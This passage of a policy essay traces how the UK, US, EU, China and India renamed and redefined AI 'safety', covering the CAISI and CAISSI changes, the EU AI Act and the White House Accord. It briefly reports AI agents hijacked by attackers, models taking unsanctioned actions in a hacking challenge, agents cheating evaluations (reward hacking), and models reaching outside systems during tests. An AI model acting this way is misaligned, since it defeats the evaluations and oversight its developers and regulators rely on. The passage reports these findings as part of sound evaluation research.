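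On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse as the risks the institute would concentrate on. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and it gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Yet in the same announcement Kyle promised its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start.

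Those statements are consistent only if bias had never been a large part of the work. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee by letter that other programmes in his department would deal with bias, including one that funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI. The government had moved responsibility for bias elsewhere, at least on paper, but those programmes don't replace an institute with early access to frontier models. If a new model understood some accents badly, and hospitals were about to use it to write their notes, the institute would be best placed to notice before release but would no longer be responsible for checking.

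Kyle's letter kept within the institute's scope another subject that the new name might seem to exclude. He warned that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Danger from the models themselves is a safety problem by Lin and colleagues' definitions, because it involves no attacker. The institute's later work matches the letter better than the name. Besides Zero Energy, its work in 2026 included counting models' unsanctioned actions in a hacking challenge, which is a test of alignment.

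The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of large technology companies, saw the change as a move towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. It pointed to the UK AI Security Institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research body. Kyle's letter describes that partnership as joint work on assessing what models can do, so the partnership only weakly supports this reading.

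### Three names for the American institute

The American AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is still part of NIST. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations".

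CAISI's new remit was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Demonstrable" favours the output harm view, since outputs are much easier to demonstrate than hidden goals. CAISI was also to assess the state of international competition in AI and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, tasks that have little to do with how dangerous a model is.

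Much of the technical work continued regardless. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group that the old institute set up to test models for national security risks, with experts from six departments and agencies. By May 2026, the group had participants from more than ten.

Research on AI agents also continued. NIST (2026) told its advisory committee that the institute had built a replica of an office software suite, filled it with realistic files and tested whether an attacker could hijack an agent working there. The institute published its first results in January 2025. Because standard tests often overestimate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts, CAISI later built a system that keeps improving its attacks and measures how much effort each model takes to exploit. Although its name does not include "safety", CAISI also published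 research on agents that cheat in evaluations to get a higher score, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called reward hacking.

The administration's clearest cut was to social harms. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told NIST to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. In March 2026 NIST still listed the revised version as upcoming. Although the administration stopped treating misinformation as a general risk, it used the same plan to ask for evaluations of Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". "Alignment" there means agreement with a party line, which a tester can judge from the model's answers.

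CAISI's published evaluations also concentrate on China. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's list of later publications includes four evaluations of Chinese models, two on DeepSeek's models and two on Z.ai's. The published record may exaggerate the change, because CAISI has agreements with three frontier laboratories that give it privileged access to their models and provide for sharing results confidentially. Outsiders can't tell how much CAISI tests American models in private.

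CAISI was renamed again in 2026, after Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The first sentence of its remit in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is unchanged from 2025 except for the new name and "SI systems" in place of "AI systems".

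Changes in its management look more important. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report there informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already described a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear political pressure could soften the centre's findings, while others expect that being closer to the president could bring it more money.

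Publication seems to have at least partly resumed. NIST's list includes work under the newest name, such as draft guidance, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people get from an AI system. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but it was still secret when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared on 10 September, so outsiders couldn't yet see what testers were supposed to look for.

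In both countries the renaming came after a change of government, so the effect of the name is hard to separate from the effect of new political priorities. The record is consistent with ministers making the decisions first and choosing names to match. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, Chris Sestito, who runs the security company HiddenLayer, called everything done up to that point "largely ineffective anyway". A name might still affect who applies for jobs at an institute or which researchers want to work with it, but these effects would take years to appear.

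International cooperation has continued without the word "safety". In November 2024 the American institute convened a network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, the network has agreed on key practices for automated tests and listed the questions that remain open. "Measurement" may now be a better shared term than "safety", since governments can agree on how to run a test while disagreeing about which dangers matter.

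### From safety to impact in Delhi

The names of the international AI summits changed in the same direction. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in 2023, France an AI Action Summit in 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, Froman writes that Narendra Modi focused the Delhi meeting on equitable access, climate resilience and inclusive growth instead of existential risk. He argues that for countries like India, the imminent danger is that a few wealthy nations will capture AI's benefits.

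No test of a model can detect that danger, because it comes from lacking access to the model. The remedy is assured access without too much dependence. This is close to the independence view, though a country could want a fair share of the benefits even if it never feared being cut off. Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, followed the summit from afar and reports that governments signed new pledges on responsible use but produced no enforceable framework. His column is therefore much stronger evidence of what leaders wanted to discuss than of any change in what regulators do.

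### Systemic risk in European law

European law relies less on the word "safety" than on detailed categories. Under the EU's AI Act, a risk from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models counts as "systemic" only if it can spread at scale and has a significant effect on the European market. That effect must come from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

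The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to comply. Developers who follow it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

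Biased lending and hiring fall under different rules in the same Act, for "high-risk" uses. One law can therefore cover much of the broad view of harm while giving its parts separate names and tests, which is roughly what Yudkowsky wanted when he objected to using one term for both preventing extinction and making loans fair. The computing threshold is a crude measure because better training methods can give dangerous capabilities to a model below the threshold, so the Act also lets the Commission designate smaller models. A foreign government's decision to cut off a hospital's assistant doesn't fit the definition well, because the harm comes from losing the model's capabilities.

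### One Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. It appears in the ordinary terms for workplace safety, cybersecurity and national security, and readers infer the meaning from context. English translators have to choose between the two words, and a 2024 standard for generative AI services from China's national cybersecurity standards committee has appeared in English as both "Basic Safety Requirements" and "Basic Security Requirements".

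The tests in that standard resemble a Western developer's. A company draws up one bank of questions that its model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first bank and no more than 5% of a sample from the second. The standard's list of 31 risks is different. It starts with political content, such as incitement to overthrow the state, and goes on to discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medical information. A model that passes may withhold both dangerous instructions and criticism of the government, and the overall refusal rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

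The breadth of the word *anquan* lets a Chinese regulator more easily treat political stability and technical reliability as one subject. It also makes it harder for foreign negotiators to know which of the two an agreement on *anquan* would cover. But it doesn't explain this policy, since English-speaking officials have also used "safety" for very different things.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 have both security and commercial aims. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that the controls aimed partly to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to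 ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft is the opposite of the American order against Fable 5 in one respect. The draft would restrict the deployment of listed models overseas, but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A foreign hospital could therefore keep using a restricted Chinese model over the internet, while a company might need a licence to install the same model in a foreign data centre. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases, so a hospital could also keep its stored copy of Kimi K3.

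### The White House Accord

The newest American definition is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
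- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved.

This combines the output harm and alignment views. The four layers omit civil rights and jobs, which Executive Order 14110 covered. The language about hacking was not in CAISI's 2025 remit, and it followed a summer in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Misalignment had now produced incidents officials could cite, so it met even the standard of a "demonstrable" risk.

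The accord is voluntary, though it mentions that laws might follow. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start".

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place. The companies also "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors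 to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The order of these dates is awkward because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor will check. Each company also sets its own standards, whereas a financial auditor compares a firm's accounts with rules that somebody else wrote, which lets investors compare firms. Under the accord, six auditors could each approve a different idea of adequate control, much as six companies could promise to monitor "alignment" without agreeing on what the word means. According to ABC News, the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies' progress.

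### The definitions side by side

Official schemes usually mix several definitions, and each definition brings its own tests and tools.

| Definition | What testers measure | Main technical method | Main policy tool | Who is responsible | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output harm | How often a model helps with harmful requests, and how hard its safeguards are to break | Refusal training, classifiers and red teaming | Testing before release | The developer | Harm from answers that look innocent, and hidden goals |
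| Broad harm | Injury, loss and unfair treatment once people use a system | Risk assessment of the system in its setting | Sector rules and incident reporting | Developers, the organisations that use AI, and regulators | Which harms to tackle first, and who has the right to decide |
| Alignment | Whether behaviour changes with what a model believes about its grader or its surroundings | Better training, interpretability and scalable oversight | Risk reports with outside review | The developer and its reviewers | Whose goals the system serves, and obedient systems in bad hands |
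| Independence | How long essential services keep working after a cut-off | Stored models and practice in switching to them | Public computing capacity and purchasing rules | The national government and service operators | Faults in the backup, and risks to other countries |
| State authority | Whether officials can inspect, restrict or stop a system | Government testing and access controls | Licences, procurement terms and export controls | The executive, with courts and legislators as a check | Abuse by the state, and goals that no official chose |

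A government can apply two of these definitions to the same company and reach opposite results. When Anthropic signed the accord, the White House trusted it to police the alignment of its own models. Four days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude those models as a supply-chain risk, partly because of the restrictions Anthropic trains into them. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against the company, is now a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord.
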